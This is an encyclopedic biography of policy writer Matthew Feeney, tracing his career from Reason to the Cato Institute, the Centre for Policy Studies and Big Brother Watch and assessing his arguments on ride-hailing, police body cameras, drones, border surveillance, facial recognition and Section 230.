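# Matthew Feeney: a career in technology and civil liberties policy, from Reason and Cato to the Centre for Policy Studies

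## Education, first jobs and Reason

Matthew Feeney is a British and American writer on technology policy. Most of his work concerns how governments use new technology and how they treat the people and companies that use it. His subjects include drones, online speech, encryption, AI, searches of electronic devices, the surveillance of immigrants and facial recognition (software that compares images of faces to identify people or verify their identity), according to *Matthew Feeney*, a speaker biography from European Students For Liberty. He began as a journalist and has since worked mostly at think tanks, which research public policy and argue for particular policies.

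Several of his employers are libertarian, meaning that they put individual liberty first and think the state should have few and limited powers. Libertarians do not fit neatly on the left or the right, because they tend to want lower taxes and fewer rules for business, but also fewer people in prison, easier immigration and tighter limits on the police.

Reason is an American libertarian magazine with a busy website, Reason.com, and the slogan "Free Minds and Free Markets". The Cato Institute is a libertarian think tank in Washington. The Centre for Policy Studies (CPS) is a centre-right think tank in London, close to the Conservative Party. Big Brother Watch is a British campaign group that opposes state surveillance and defends free speech through lobbying, lawsuits and investigations.

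Feeney's posts run as follows, with dates where there are any:

- Institute of Economic Affairs, London: communications consultant, before he joined Reason
- Liberal Democrats, UK: role and dates unknown
- The American Conservative: intern, before he joined Reason
- Reason: assistant editor, from November 2012 at the latest until about May 2014
- Cato Institute: policy analyst, from 2014; later director of its Project on Emerging Technologies
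- Centre for Policy Studies: head of technology and innovation, until January 2025
- Big Brother Watch: advocacy manager, from January 2025

Feeney (2025), on the Bluesky account *Matthew Feeney*, said farewell to the CPS on 3 January 2025 and wrote on 8 January that he was in his first week at Big Brother Watch, so biographies that still place him at the CPS are out of date. He may have since moved again. Big Brother Watch's undated staff page, *Our team*, lists Jack Coulson as head of advocacy and does not list Feeney, though no announcement of his departure has turned up.

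### Reading, London and an internship

Feeney earned a BA and an MA in philosophy at the University of Reading, according to the Cato Institute's *Matthew Feeney*. His biographies do not give the year of either degree or a thesis subject, and they give only slightly more detail about the jobs that followed.

The best source for Feeney's first jobs is a note on contributors that Reason published while he worked there. It lists him as a communications consultant at the Institute of Economic Affairs and an intern at The American Conservative. The Institute describes itself as an educational charity and free market think tank that aims to explain how markets help to solve economic and social problems. A communications consultant there would normally deal with the press and publicity, but no source describes what Feeney did or for how long.

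Patrick Buchanan, Scott McConnell and Taki Theodoracopulos founded The American Conservative, a magazine of the American right. It was never a libertarian publication, but its June 2012 masthead listed the libertarians Sheldon Richman and Justin Raimondo as contributing editors, alongside traditionalist conservatives such as Paul Gottfried (The American Conservative, 2012). Many of these writers disliked American wars abroad, a theme that Feeney often took up at Reason. It is unclear whether he picked up the theme at The American Conservative or arrived with it.

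Feeney's work for the Liberal Democrats is the least documented of his early jobs. A short biography in Cato Unbound, the Cato Institute's online journal, mentions his dual citizenship and lists the party among his former employers, but doesn't describe his role. He could have been a researcher, a press officer or a campaign worker. Reason's note omits the party.

In Britain, "liberal" can still mean someone who wants the state kept small in economic as well as private life, which makes it less odd that Feeney worked for both a free-market institute and a centrist party. *UKIP Pulls Libertarians in the Wrong Direction*, a Reason post from the years when the Liberal Democrats governed in coalition with the Conservatives, described the Liberal Democrats' classical liberal wing as a minority that other members openly scorned. Feeney still uses the word on his Bluesky profile, which carries the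 line "I'm a liberal and I'm against this sort of thing", in quotation marks and presumably as a joke.

### Assistant editor

Feeney's time at Reason has to be dated from the news in his headlines. The author line doesn't help, because Reason's website now prints "policy analyst at the Cato Institute" under all his articles, including those from 2013, before he joined Cato. In Reason's archive of his work, one post previews the ballot measures of "tomorrow", the day of the presidential election in November 2012. Another, on the reaction abroad to Obama's foreign policy, is slightly older. He may have started some months before that, since Reason's newsfeed, where he was an assistant editor, was new in May 2012.

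Feeney's last run of regular posts in Reason's archive covers events of April and May 2014, including new American sanctions over Ukraine and Toronto mayor Rob Ford's break from his re-election campaign to seek help for alcohol abuse. By 30 September 2014 Feeney was at the Cato Institute, which on that date added *The Uber Effect* (2014), a press article quoting him on taxi regulation, to its file of cuttings.

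Reason's contributors' note places Feeney at Reason 24/7, a newsfeed that gathered stories from around the internet, while Cato's biography lists him as assistant editor of Reason.com. These may be two names for one job or reflect a small promotion. Much of the work was quick. In *A.M. Links*, Feeney (2013) compiled the morning digest for 25 January 2013. Its headline listed a Nebraska lawmaker's bill against police drones, a property rights case in Massachusetts, the Los Angeles police using an anti-terrorism tool on ordinary crimes, a quarrel between two New Jersey Democrats, and the director of the next Star Wars film. Police technology supplied two of the five items, and the drone bill came first, though little should be read into this because an editor who picks links is not making an argument.

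According to Reason's archive, he also wrote in the spring of 2014 about drug sentencing, same-sex marriage in Kentucky, prison inmates signing up for health insurance, the bankruptcy of the Bitcoin exchange Mt. Gox and a missing Malaysian airliner. One of his lighter pieces argued that the future King George VII would do more to limit political power than any future American president. Judging by the headlines from late 2012 and spring 2014, he wrote more about foreign affairs than about technology.

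Feeney was a committed non-interventionist, believing that a country should keep out of other countries' conflicts unless its own safety is at stake. At the end of 2012 he criticized the Obama administration's policies in Libya and Syria. In March 2014, as Russia was taking Crimea, he argued that Republicans in Congress should stop demanding that the United States do something and accept that it could not be the world's policeman. In a third article he advised Rand Paul, the Republican senator most sympathetic to libertarians, to talk about money, arguing that an interventionist policy was expensive as well as often unwise. This advice was tactical, because it offered a reason to oppose intervention to voters who cared little about Syria but did care about the budget. It also made war part of the general libertarian complaint about government spending.

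Feeney also judged parties by their stance on immigration, whatever their affiliation. In an article in Reason's archive, *'Pro-Freedom' Parties That Aren't on Immigration*, he criticised parties in Europe and the United States that talk about freedom but abandon it on immigration. A Reason post on UKIP, the party that campaigned to take Britain out of the European Union, examines one such case, though it is not certain that Feeney wrote it. The post acknowledges that hostility to the EU can go with support for free markets, but argues that UKIP's programme would enlarge the state in most of the areas where a libertarian wants it smaller. It cites the party's plans for a five-year ban on permanent immigration, 40 percent more spending on defence, twice as many prison places, and automatic heavy sentences for repeat offenders.

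Immigration later became part of Feeney's work on technology, because governments police borders with drones, databases and cameras. In January 2025, he wrote on Bluesky that a country had to choose between mass deportation and civil liberties.

### Surveillance and online speech

Feeney's work at Reason dealt with technology mostly when it was in the news. In June 2013 newspapers began to publish documents that Edward Snowden, who worked for a private contractor, had taken from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the American government. Within days Feeney was discussing the affair with the left-wing broadcaster Thom Hartmann. They argued over whether privatisation was responsible for the scandal and who should be in charge of the intelligence agencies, the two questions with which Feeney (2013) introduced the video in *Matthew Feeney Talks Privatization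 and the NSA With Thom Hartmann*.

Those questions are awkward for a libertarian, because moving work from the state to private firms is a standard libertarian remedy, and in this case a private firm's employee had access to the state's most intrusive programmes. A critic could say that outsourcing had spread the power to spy among companies with a financial interest in more spying. The obvious libertarian answer is that the problem is the power itself, which only a government can grant and which would be just as dangerous in the hands of civil servants. That is a good answer, but it doesn't settle whether contractors, once they profit from a programme, make it harder to end.

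Feeney kept covering the story, reporting in Reason that autumn that the NSA had delayed installing anti-leak software at the base where Snowden worked. In May 2014 he covered the USA Freedom Act, a bill to rein in the agency that the White House had praised but privacy activists still doubted. His summary line joked that a bill with that name had to be great. That month he also reported on Rand Paul's threat to block a judicial nominee who had reportedly written a secret memo justifying the killing of Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen who had died in a drone strike in Yemen. The story combined Feeney's interests in foreign policy, technology and the rights of the individual against the state.

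*David Cameron Supports Boycott of Sites That Don't Tackle Abuse Online* (Feeney, 2013), a piece about British social media, comes closest to his later work. Feeney wrote it in August 2013, shortly after a 14-year-old girl killed herself following bullying on the question-and-answer site ask.fm. Cameron, then prime minister, had urged people to boycott websites that failed to deal with abuse. Twitter users had already sent threats of rape and murder to a member of parliament and to feminists who supported putting Jane Austen on the ten-pound note. Police had made three arrests, and people were calling for Twitter to add a button for reporting abuse.

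Feeney did not object to a boycott, since individuals are free to avoid any site they like, and he was reassured that Cameron had not called for a new law. He repeated a point made by Alex Deane of Big Brother Watch, the group Feeney would join more than eleven years later, that threats of rape and murder were already illegal in Britain, both online and offline. He concluded that the government did not need to get more involved, however unpleasant the threats and however sad the suicide. He closed with a long extract from an article by a colleague, Greg Beato, on Twitter's policy at the time, under which the company did not actively monitor posts and intervened only for a few things such as impersonation, breach of copyright and specific threats of violence.

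This is an early example of light-touch regulation, which relies on existing law and narrow rules against shown harms instead of broad new rules or prior approval. The argument is strong on the Jane Austen threats, because the police used an existing law and a second law against the same conduct would have added little. It is much weaker on the case that set off the debate. A teenager can suffer terribly from messages that contain no threat, and Feeney did not say which existing law would have helped the girl on ask.fm. He may have thought that none should, and that parents, users and the sites had to deal with cruelty that stops short of crime. That position is defensible, but it needs a different argument from the one about threats.

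Feeney thought the report button was perhaps well meant but worrying, and left the explanation to a video of Deane. A private company's choice to add a button doesn't involve the government, so his worry was most likely that users would report opinions they disliked to get them taken down. Ten years later Parliament rejected the view that existing law was enough and passed the Online Safety Act, which puts duties on online services over illegal content and content harmful to children.

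### The turn to technology

No interview or podcast has come to light in which Feeney explains how he ended up in technology policy. The closest is a discussion from his Cato years with Aaron Powell and Adam Bates, *How New Technology Is Changing Law Enforcement*, in which he explained why he thought the subject mattered. Powell said that police had always adopted new technology and asked what was different now. Feeney answered that the threat to privacy had become a particular concern, and that even tools reformers wanted, such as body cameras, could do frightening things without rules to govern them.

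Feeney's bylines suggest that he was a general reporter with firm views on state power, and that he often covered technology because much of the news about state power in 2013 and 2014 involved it. He wrote about the NSA, drones, online abuse, and an actor's copyright claim over the film *Innocence of Muslims*, which Google was fighting to keep on YouTube.

The inference explains his later work on surveillance well, but it does not explain his first subject at Cato, ride-hailing, as well. Feeney was soon criticising the Nevada Taxicab Authority for impounding Uber drivers' cars, a dispute about competition and licensing that had little to do with privacy. Perhaps Cato needed someone on that topic and he was available. His Reason articles on Bitcoin and on a video game with more players than Iceland has people show some interest in the economics of technology, but hardly enough to predict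 that he would specialise in ride-hailing.

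## Policy analyst at the Cato Institute: ride-hailing, body cameras and drones

Feeney joined the Cato Institute between May and September 2014. His Cato biography gives no starting date and describes only his later work as a director, on new technologies and civil liberties, so his publications are the best guide to what Cato first wanted from him. By the end of 2016 he had written three long papers for its Policy Analysis series, on ride-hailing, police body cameras and police drones. In each he asked what rules a new technology needed. He wanted fewer rules for companies and more for the police, which is consistent for a libertarian because people can refuse a company's service but not police surveillance.

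### Ride-hailing

Uber and Lyft connect passengers with drivers who use their own cars. By late 2014 several Uber drivers faced accusations of rape, harassment or assault, and critics wanted to hold the companies to the same rules as taxis. Feeney opposed this in the Washington Post. He argued that FBI background checks had gaps of their own and that Uber, whose business depended on trust, had a strong incentive to keep passengers safe.

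A full study, *Is Ridesharing Safe?* (Feeney, 2015), followed on 27 January 2015. It compared the safety of ride-hailing and taxis for drivers, passengers and third parties. Feeney's strongest argument was that ride-hailing is safer for drivers. A taxi driver carries cash and picks up strangers, while an app takes the payment and identifies the customer, so a robber has less to steal and is more likely to be caught. For passengers, the main issue was whom the companies allowed to drive. The companies' checks covered the previous seven years. Longardner (2015), in *Uber, Lyft As Safe As Taxis*, reported that Feeney considered these checks adequate and found no evidence that passengers were in more danger than in taxis.

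That is weaker than showing that the two are equally safe, and there was little data on whether they were. San Francisco's police, for instance, did not keep crime figures in a form that would answer the question.

Feeney agreed with taxi drivers that they had to compete with less regulated rivals, but the Cato Institute's summary of the study recommends modernising the "outdated and heavy-handed restrictions on taxis" instead of extending them to Uber. He developed the point the next month in the lead essay of a debate on the sharing economy. According to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, the other contributors included Dean Baker, co-founder of the Center for Economic and Policy Research. Baker also wanted taxis and Uber to compete on equal terms, but with one set of safety rules for everyone. He replied in Cato Unbound's *Make Safety Standards Universal* (2015) that if Uber had written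 good rules, the government could adopt them and apply them to taxis too. The two disagreed about who should enforce safety, which matters because a company can relax its own rules when they become expensive.

New allegations against Uber soon put the study to a hard test. In August 2015 the district attorneys of San Francisco and Los Angeles expanded a consumer protection lawsuit against the company. They had found that Uber's checks missed the criminal records of 25 drivers, who had given thousands of rides, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Prosecutors* (2015). The alleged convictions included murder and sex crimes, Fortune (2015) reported. Courthouse News also listed kidnapping for ransom, armed assault and burglary. It reported that five drivers had drunk-driving convictions from the previous seven years, the period Uber claimed to search.

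The law firm Chatten-Brown & Carstens (2015) attached the complaint to a letter opposing Uber pick-ups at Los Angeles airport. In the complaint, the prosecutors explained how a check could miss a conviction. Taxi regulators in California's ten largest cities required fingerprints, which the state's justice department compared with its own records and the FBI's. Uber's contractors instead searched commercial databases using the name and other details the applicant supplied. A search by name can wrongly attribute a stranger's record to an innocent applicant, or miss the conviction of one who has changed his name or used his brother's identity.

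The prosecutors also disputed Uber's claim that the law stopped it from looking back more than seven years. They wrote that federal law set no time limit on reporting convictions and that California's limit ran from the end of a prison term or parole. Uber could therefore have learned of a 1995 murder conviction if the driver had left prison on parole in 2014.

Feeney does not seem to have answered the prosecutors directly. His Washington Post article had linked to a 2013 National Employment Law Project report on errors in FBI records. Uber's staff also cited the report, and the prosecutors pointed out that it praised California for tracking down missing information before releasing a record. His objection to FBI checks was therefore weaker in California than in states that did not do this.

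Feeney came closest to replying in June 2016, when *Eric Holder*, a Creators syndicated column on fingerprinting, quoted him. He said that no form of transport was free of risk, but that a person would have to want to be caught to commit a crime in an Uber car, because the app identifies both driver and passenger. This is a good argument that the app helps solve crimes, but a weaker one that it prevents them, since it assumes an attacker who thinks ahead. It also assumes that the company knows who the driver is, which the prosecutors doubted.

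Uber settled in April 2016 without admitting wrongdoing. The Los Angeles County District Attorney's Office's *Los Angeles and San Francisco County District Attorneys Reach $25 Million Settlement* (2016) put the immediate penalty at $10 million, with the other $15 million due only if Uber broke the terms within two years. An injunction barred Uber from making misleading statements about its checks, but the announced terms did not require fingerprinting. The case had concerned Uber's advertising. The prosecutors had not compared crime in Uber cars with crime in taxis, so the 25 drivers were evidence that Uber's checks had flaws but not that taxis were safer.

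Massachusetts provided a larger sample after it began checking drivers itself. Leblanc (2017), in *State*, reported that more than 62,000 Uber and Lyft drivers passed and about 8,200 failed. The largest group of rejections was mostly for suspended licences, short driving histories or repeated serious driving offences, but more than 300 applicants had felony convictions and 51 were registered sex offenders. Some drivers failed because the state's criteria were stricter, but the numbers of felons and sex offenders make it hard to call the companies' own screening adequate.

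Whether ride-hailing is safer than taxis remains unsettled. *Ridesharing and Taxi Safety*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that 45 states and Washington DC required criminal checks for ride-hailing drivers. Only 10 states required them for taxi drivers, though cities often regulate taxis themselves. In newer work, GAO counted 424 assaults linked to ride-hailing or taxis in Los Angeles from 2021 to 2023, less than 1 percent of the city's reported assaults. That figure combines the two services, so it cannot show which is safer.

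### Police body cameras

In August 2014 a police officer in Ferguson, Missouri, shot and killed Michael Brown, an unarmed 18-year-old. Witnesses disagreed about what had happened, and the officer had no camera. The Obama administration then proposed $75 million to help police forces buy 50,000 body cameras. In *Watching the Watchmen*, Feeney (2015) asked whether the cameras worked and what rules should govern their use. He supported them because they might deter abuse and could provide evidence when it happened anyway.

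His main evidence on deterrence came from an experiment in Rialto, California. Researchers randomly assigned cameras to 489 of 988 shifts worked by 54 officers. Officers used force 8 times in the shifts with cameras and 17 times in the 499 without. Feeney called the result reassuring but hardly conclusive, noting that the sample was small and that the police chief had made other reforms around the same time. The Cato Institute paper also covers Mesa, Arizona, where complaints against 50 officers with cameras fell from 30 to 18 in a year. In Phoenix, complaints fell by 23 percent among officers with cameras and rose by 10.6 percent in a comparison group.

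In October 2017 David Yokum, Anita Ravishankar and Alexander Coppock published the results of a much larger randomised trial in Washington DC, which supported his caution. They assigned 1,189 officers to wear cameras and 1,035 to go without, then compared the groups on measures that included use of force and complaints from the public. The differences were small and none was statistically significant, so chance could easily account for them.

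Cameras may still change behaviour in some cases. Washington's police had already been through years of reform, which may have left less to improve, and officers without cameras often worked beside colleagues who had them. But the trial is much better evidence than Rialto's 25 incidents, and after it there is little reason to expect a large drop in the use of force wherever a city buys cameras.

The case for cameras as evidence still holds. In July 2015 a University of Cincinnati officer, Ray Tensing, shot and killed an unarmed driver, Samuel DuBose, and said that DuBose's car had dragged him. Tensing's own camera showed that it had not, and prosecutors charged him with murder. Feeney also gave examples of footage that cleared officers. But video does not guarantee a verdict. Two juries failed to agree in the Tensing case, and prosecutors dropped it in 2017. If cameras are valuable mainly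 as evidence, the rules on recording and access to footage matter even more than Feeney supposed.

Feeney wanted officers to record whenever they answered an emergency call or carried out a search, arrest, detention or traffic stop, or reasonably expected to. They would tell people about the camera as soon as practicable and leave it running until the incident ended. They would not have to record casual chats, informants or visits to schools, and would record in hospitals only for an emergency call, arrest or detention. He thought constant recording would intrude on the public and let managers search officers' private conversations without a specific reason.

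He adapted his proposal for storing footage from a scheme by Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union. Police would "flag" footage of an arrest, a detention, a use of force or an incident that led to a complaint. Anyone who appeared in a recording could flag it too.

| Footage | Who could see it | How long police would keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Unflagged | People who appear in it and their lawyers, if they do not publish it | Ideally a month at most, or until the deadline for complaints |
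| Flagged, in a public place | Anyone who requests footage of that incident, with little editing | Much longer |
| Flagged, inside a home | People who appear in it, their lawyers or next of kin, who may publish it | Much longer |

The rule for homes protects people from neighbours who want to watch footage of a police raid, and it prevents the police from suppressing the recording. It works less well when two people in the same home disagree. After a domestic assault, for example, one may want to publish the video while the other is desperate to keep it private, and Feeney did not say who should prevail.

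His most contested rule would stop officers from watching the footage before they reported a use of force. Most of the police executives in a 2014 survey took the opposite view. One said that an officer who honestly mistook a phone for a gun would look like a liar once the video came out. Feeney answered that the legality of force depends partly on what the officer believed at the time, and that nobody can recover that belief once the officer has seen the recording. He added that police do not let other witnesses watch the footage first. His argument is the stronger one, and an officer could add a second statement after watching. In a later article for the Cato Institute, he criticised a $1 million award to the Los Angeles police for cameras. The department required officers to watch the footage before they reported a fatal use of force.

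Cost was the other constraint. Staff in Mesa needed 30.5 hours to edit three videos for release, and Baltimore expected to pay up to $2.6 million a year for storage and staff. Feeney suggested charging journalists and commercial users for some of the editing, while giving free copies to the people filmed. He wanted states and cities to set their own policies without the influence of federal money. Some police forces now hope that AI will reduce the work. R Street's *The Past, Present, and Future of Police Body Cameras* (2025) examines tools that manage video and newer systems that detect threats and raise alerts. Feeney's rules specify who may watch a recording but barely address software that acts on the footage.

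### Police drones

Unlike an officer's body camera, a drone can look over a fence. In *Surveillance Takes Wing*, published in December 2016, Feeney (2016) concluded that the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars unreasonable searches and seizures, gave people very little protection from police drones.

The usual test comes from *Katz v. United States* (1967), a case about an FBI listening device on a public telephone booth. Police carry out a "search" if they intrude on a person's actual expectation of privacy and society regards that expectation as reasonable. If there is no search, they need no warrant. The Supreme Court has applied this test, and related ideas, to several kinds of observation:

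- *California v. Ciraolo* (1986): police flew over a fenced back garden at 1,000 feet and saw marijuana. By five votes to four, the Court ruled that they needed no warrant.
- *Dow Chemical v. United States* (1986): inspectors photographed a chemical plant from the air with a precision mapping camera. The Court allowed this too, but suggested that more sophisticated equipment might require a warrant.
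- *Florida v. Riley* (1989): a police officer looked at a suspected marijuana grower's property from a helicopter at 400 feet. Again the Court required no warrant, though no single opinion had a majority.
- *Kyllo v. United States* (2001): police need a warrant to scan a house with a thermal camera.
- *United States v. Jones* (2012): police carried out a search when they attached a GPS tracker to a car and followed it for four weeks.

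Feeney thought the *Katz* test was circular, because people's expectations of privacy depend on what courts allow, and courts then rule based on those expectations. He also thought the garden ruling was wrong about Dante Ciraolo, who had put up six- and ten-foot fences and clearly expected privacy. The Court had reasoned that a policeman on a truck or a double-decker bus might have seen over them. In *Riley*, Justice Brennan had imagined a silent helicopter that police could hover above a courtyard to see what people were reading. Feeney wrote in the Cato Institute paper that by 2016 police could buy something close to it.

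*Jones* offered some hope, but the justices disagreed about why the tracker was a search. Justice Scalia's opinion for the Court relied on the physical intrusion onto the car, which is no help against a drone that touches nothing. Other justices worried about long-term monitoring itself. Their reasoning supports the "mosaic" theory, under which many observations in public can together amount to a search even if none of them would alone. Feeney saw the attraction, but asked why the limit should fall before four weeks and not at three weeks or 12 days. He preferred to have legislatures write clear rules:

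- Police would need a warrant for drone surveillance, but not for tasks such as finding a lost hiker.
- Drones would carry no weapons, including supposedly non-lethal ones.
- Police could use facial recognition and similar software on drone footage only in violent crime investigations, and only with databases of people convicted of violent crimes.
- Thermal cameras would require a warrant unless police were looking for a suspect or missing person.
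- Police would delete most footage after 90 days, but keep records of arrests, searches and uses of force for longer, perhaps three years.
- Departments would regularly publish the number, purpose and total hours of their flights.

Suppose an anonymous caller tells police that someone is growing marijuana behind a tall fence, in a state where it is illegal. An officer hovers a drone with an ordinary camera at 300 feet for two minutes and films the plants. Under *Ciraolo* and *Riley*, the officer could argue that this was not a search because anyone flying lawfully overhead might have seen the plants. The film could then support a warrant to enter the garden. To point a thermal camera at the house, the officer would first need a warrant under *Kyllo*. If the drone returned every day for a month, the owner could cite the concurring opinions in *Jones* but might not win.

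Under Feeney's rules, the officer would need a warrant before the first flight. An anonymous call would probably not be enough to get one, so the police would need other evidence. If a child had gone missing nearby, the police could fly the drone at once. When Feeney wrote, Florida and at least 11 other states already had some form of warrant requirement for police drones.

Gregory McNeal, a law professor, had argued in a paper for Brookings, a Washington think tank, that such laws went too far. Police might want to film a marathon in case of a bombing, but could not get a warrant without already suspecting someone. Spectators and television crews film the race anyway, so a drone would add little intrusion. This is a fair objection to a blanket rule. Feeney's exception for flights that are not searches might cover the marathon, but he also wanted a warrant requirement to keep drones from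 patrolling ordinary streets. He did not explain how a law should distinguish these patrols from filming a marathon.

His fear of patrols had some basis. Baltimore's police had secretly tested a camera system on manned aircraft for months in 2016, and the police chief of Dayton, Ohio, said of a similar system, "I want them to be worried that we're watching". Courts have since moved some way towards Feeney's position on long-term tracking. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Supreme Court required a warrant for a week of phone location records, and in 2021 a federal appeals court ruled against a later version of Baltimore's programme. Neither decision overturned *Ciraolo*, so police may still be able to fly briefly over a back garden without a warrant unless state law requires one.

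## Director of Cato's Project on Emerging Technologies

Feeney became director of Cato's Project on Emerging Technologies between December 2016, when he published his police drone study as a policy analyst, and July 2018. *Examining Warrantless Smartphone Searches at the Border* (2018), a statement he sent to a Senate committee on 11 July, is the earliest dated document to give his new title. The project dealt with new technologies and civil liberties. It may have begun with his promotion, but no founding date has turned up. He still held the post in July 2021 and later left for the CPS.

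He also contributed a chapter to *Visions of Liberty*, a book from Cato's website Libertarianism.org.

### Border surveillance

President Trump wanted a wall along the Mexican border, and some members of Congress proposed a "virtual wall" of drones and other technology instead. Bier and Feeney (2018) replied in *Drones on the Border* that the government's existing border drones caught few people and threatened the privacy of Americans living nearby. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the agency that includes the Border Patrol, had nine Predator B drones, a version of a military model.

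From 2013 to 2016 the Border Patrol credited drones with fewer than 8,000 of its 1.7 million apprehensions, or about 0.5 percent. The drones cost $255 million over the same years, or $32,000 per apprehension, compared with an average of under $9,000 for all apprehensions. Each drone flew an average of only 1 hour and 35 minutes a day, and in 2016 bad weather alone grounded a fifth of the flights.

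The $32,000 figure is probably too high. It includes the cost of every flight hour, but Bier and Feeney note elsewhere in the Cato Institute brief that only about half the hours supported the Border Patrol. Counting half the cost gives roughly $16,000 per apprehension, which is still well above the average and excludes the pay of the agents who made the arrests, so their conclusion holds.

Their privacy argument is in tension with their argument about cost, because a drone that rarely flies, stays above 19,000 feet and cannot make out a face is also a poor tool for spying on residents. They were more worried about the smaller drones that CBP was testing, which fly low enough to identify people. In 2016 the government had asked companies for small drones with facial recognition.

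Bier and Feeney also showed that CBP used its drones for more than patrolling the border. It flew 687 missions for other agencies from 2010 to 2012, and later spent 416 flight hours helping state and local police, often without recording which force had asked. Texas required its police to get a warrant for most drone searches, but CBP did not say whether it followed such state laws when helping local forces. A police department might therefore avoid the warrant requirement by borrowing a federal drone. Bier and Feeney wanted CBP to wind down the programme. Failing that, they wanted it to keep its drones within five miles of the border, obey state warrant laws and not use facial recognition.

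That November, Feeney (2018) extended the argument to immigration enforcement as a whole in *Walling Off Liberty*. To find people it can deport, the government has to collect information about everyone, because citizens and immigrants share homes, roads, workplaces and airports. About two-thirds of Americans live within 100 miles of a border or coast, where CBP has wider powers to stop and search vehicles.

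His clearest example was the search of phones at airports, where CBP officers could look through a citizen's phone without any suspicion. They needed reasonable suspicion only to connect it to equipment that copies or analyses the contents. In January 2017 officers pressed Sidd Bikkannavar, an American who worked for NASA and was returning from racing solar-powered cars in Chile, to reveal his passcode. They found nothing of interest. CBP searched the devices of 14,993 arriving travellers in the six months to March 2017, up from 8,383 a year earlier. Feeney wanted Congress to require probable cause for these searches, the standard police must normally meet to get a warrant.

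He was just as concerned about databases. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people inside the country, had given Palantir a $41 million contract for a system that held details of victims, witnesses and employers as well as suspects. ICE was also recruiting local police under the 287(g) programme, which trains them to enforce immigration law. The number of participating agencies rose from 32 in February 2017 to 78 in October 2018.

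Feeney argued that this made ordinary policing harder because immigrants and their relatives would stop reporting crimes. In Houston, rape reports from Hispanic residents fell by 42.8 percent in early 2017 compared with a year earlier, while reports from other residents fell by 8.2 percent. He conceded that it was too early to blame Trump's policies. Three months of data from one city could not establish the cause, but the gap is large enough to be worrying.

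Feeney's broader warning about ICE and its data has held up well, and now looks more prescient than his fear of facial recognition drones. *Understanding ICE Surveillance and its Civil Rights Implications* (Gibbons-Shapiro, 2026) describes how ICE gathers locations, biometric data and records of online behaviour from private companies and other parts of government. The Marshall Project (2026) reported that an agent in Minneapolis addressed a citizen by name while she was following ICE agents to observe them. The agent may have used facial recognition, but the government would not say. In Reason, Tuccille (2026) argued that the government was turning immigration surveillance on Americans.

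### Facial recognition

Facial recognition software converts an image of a face into numbers and measures how similar they are to the numbers for another face. ITIF's *Statement to the House Committee on Oversight and Reform Regarding Facial Recognition* (2019) distinguishes two uses. A one-to-one check asks whether two images show the same person, as when an airport gate compares a traveller with a passport photograph. A one-to-many search compares one image with a database. Police might submit a picture from a shop's camera and receive a list of the most similar faces, or of every face above a chosen similarity threshold.

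A false match occurs when the software links the picture to the wrong person. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more true ones. Searching a larger database also produces more false matches. If the software wrongly matches two strangers once in every 100,000 comparisons, a search of 30 million photographs would produce about 300 false matches, while a search of 30,000 would produce one only about a quarter of the time. According to the U.S. House of Representatives transcript of a 2019 hearing, the committee's chairman said that more than half of American adults were in facial recognition databases and that the technology misidentified women and minorities much more often than white men.

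Feeney gave his fullest proposals on police use of facial recognition in a letter that Andy Biggs, a Republican congressman, submitted to a House hearing in July 2021. He would let police search only for people wanted on warrants for violent or other serious crimes, and for missing people whose relatives or guardians had supplied images. Police would have to delete irrelevant data regularly. They could not search driving licence photographs or the billions of pictures that Clearview AI, a company whose service ten federal agencies were then using, had copied from social media. Most peaceful protesters and worshippers would be safe from identification because they would not be in the database.

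Before police could use the technology even for permitted purposes, they would have to explain it to the public and allow perhaps six months for comments. The source code and the data used to build the system would have to be open to anyone. Police would also have to demonstrate "at least a 95 percent identity confidence threshold" across races, sexes and ages.

Two of these conditions need more work. A confidence threshold is a setting on the software and does not measure how often the software is right. If Feeney meant that the software should be right 95 percent of the time, a camera checking 10,000 innocent passers-by could still raise 500 false alarms. Publishing the data used to build a system could also reveal the faces of the people in it, which would conflict with the law's aim of protecting privacy.

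His limits on databases had become stricter over time. In his 2016 drone study he would have let police search for people convicted of violent crimes, and in 2018 he still accepted databases of people with a history of violence. By 2021 he would exclude anyone who had served a sentence and was not wanted for anything new. But he set no separate rule for live facial recognition, which checks people walking past a camera against a watchlist, and a database of wanted people could easily serve as that watchlist.

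ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, supports wider police use of facial recognition. It argues that bans and moratoriums would make police less effective at protecting the public, and that Congress should instead ensure that government use is fair and reliable. This argument is strongest when a detective has a clear picture of a murderer but no name. Feeney's proposed database would help only if the murderer were already wanted for something else. He answered that most of the available photographs show law-abiding people, whom the police should not put in a "perpetual lineup". That is a good reason to protect them from routine searches, but in his letter he does not consider how many serious crimes would go unsolved as a result. A judge could perhaps approve a wider search in a murder case.

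Supporters of a complete ban argue that even accurate software is dangerous because it would let police identify everyone at a demonstration. They also argue that officials will loosen any limits once the cameras and databases exist. San Francisco banned its own agencies from using facial recognition in 2019. In *Testimony In Support of Limits on Funding for Face Recognition Surveillance*, POGO asked Congress for a milder measure, restrictions on federal money for police systems.

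Feeney replied that rules could prevent the worst abuses while still letting police find fugitives and missing people. He also wanted to protect private uses such as payments and help for the visually impaired, though a ban limited to the police would not affect those. The best evidence against his position is his own work on the border, where he had shown how tools bought for one purpose spread to others. Congress also did not adopt the rules his compromise depended on. The US Commission on Civil Rights later warned that agencies were using facial recognition without adequate standards, oversight or training, Biometric Update reported.

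### Section 230

Feeney wanted Congress to act on surveillance but mostly to leave the law on online speech alone. Section 230, passed in 1996, shields websites from most liability for what their users post. In *Defending the Indispensable*, Feeney (2020) traced it to two libel cases against early online services. In 1991 a federal court ruled that CompuServe, which did not control what appeared in a newsletter on its service, was more like a bookshop than a publisher. In 1995 a New York court ruled that Prodigy was a publisher because it screened and removed messages. A company could therefore reduce its legal risk by not removing anything.

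Congressmen Chris Cox, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, wrote Section 230 to end this dilemma. Under one part, a service is not the publisher or speaker of what someone else posts. If a reader libels someone in a comment beneath a New York Times article, that person can sue only the reader, though the newspaper can still be sued for libel in the article itself. Another part protects a service when it removes, in good faith, material it finds objectionable, even if it is legal. The protection does not cover federal crimes, copyright claims or some claims over sex trafficking.

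Feeney's main argument for keeping the law was that a website facing lawsuits over users' posts would remove anything that looked risky, including many legal posts. Facebook and Google could pay for the lawyers and moderators, but a new rival might not be able to. He cited Europe, where a service could become liable if it left material up after a complaint. An English court had ruled against the internet provider Demon after it took two weeks to remove a post that a physicist called defamatory.

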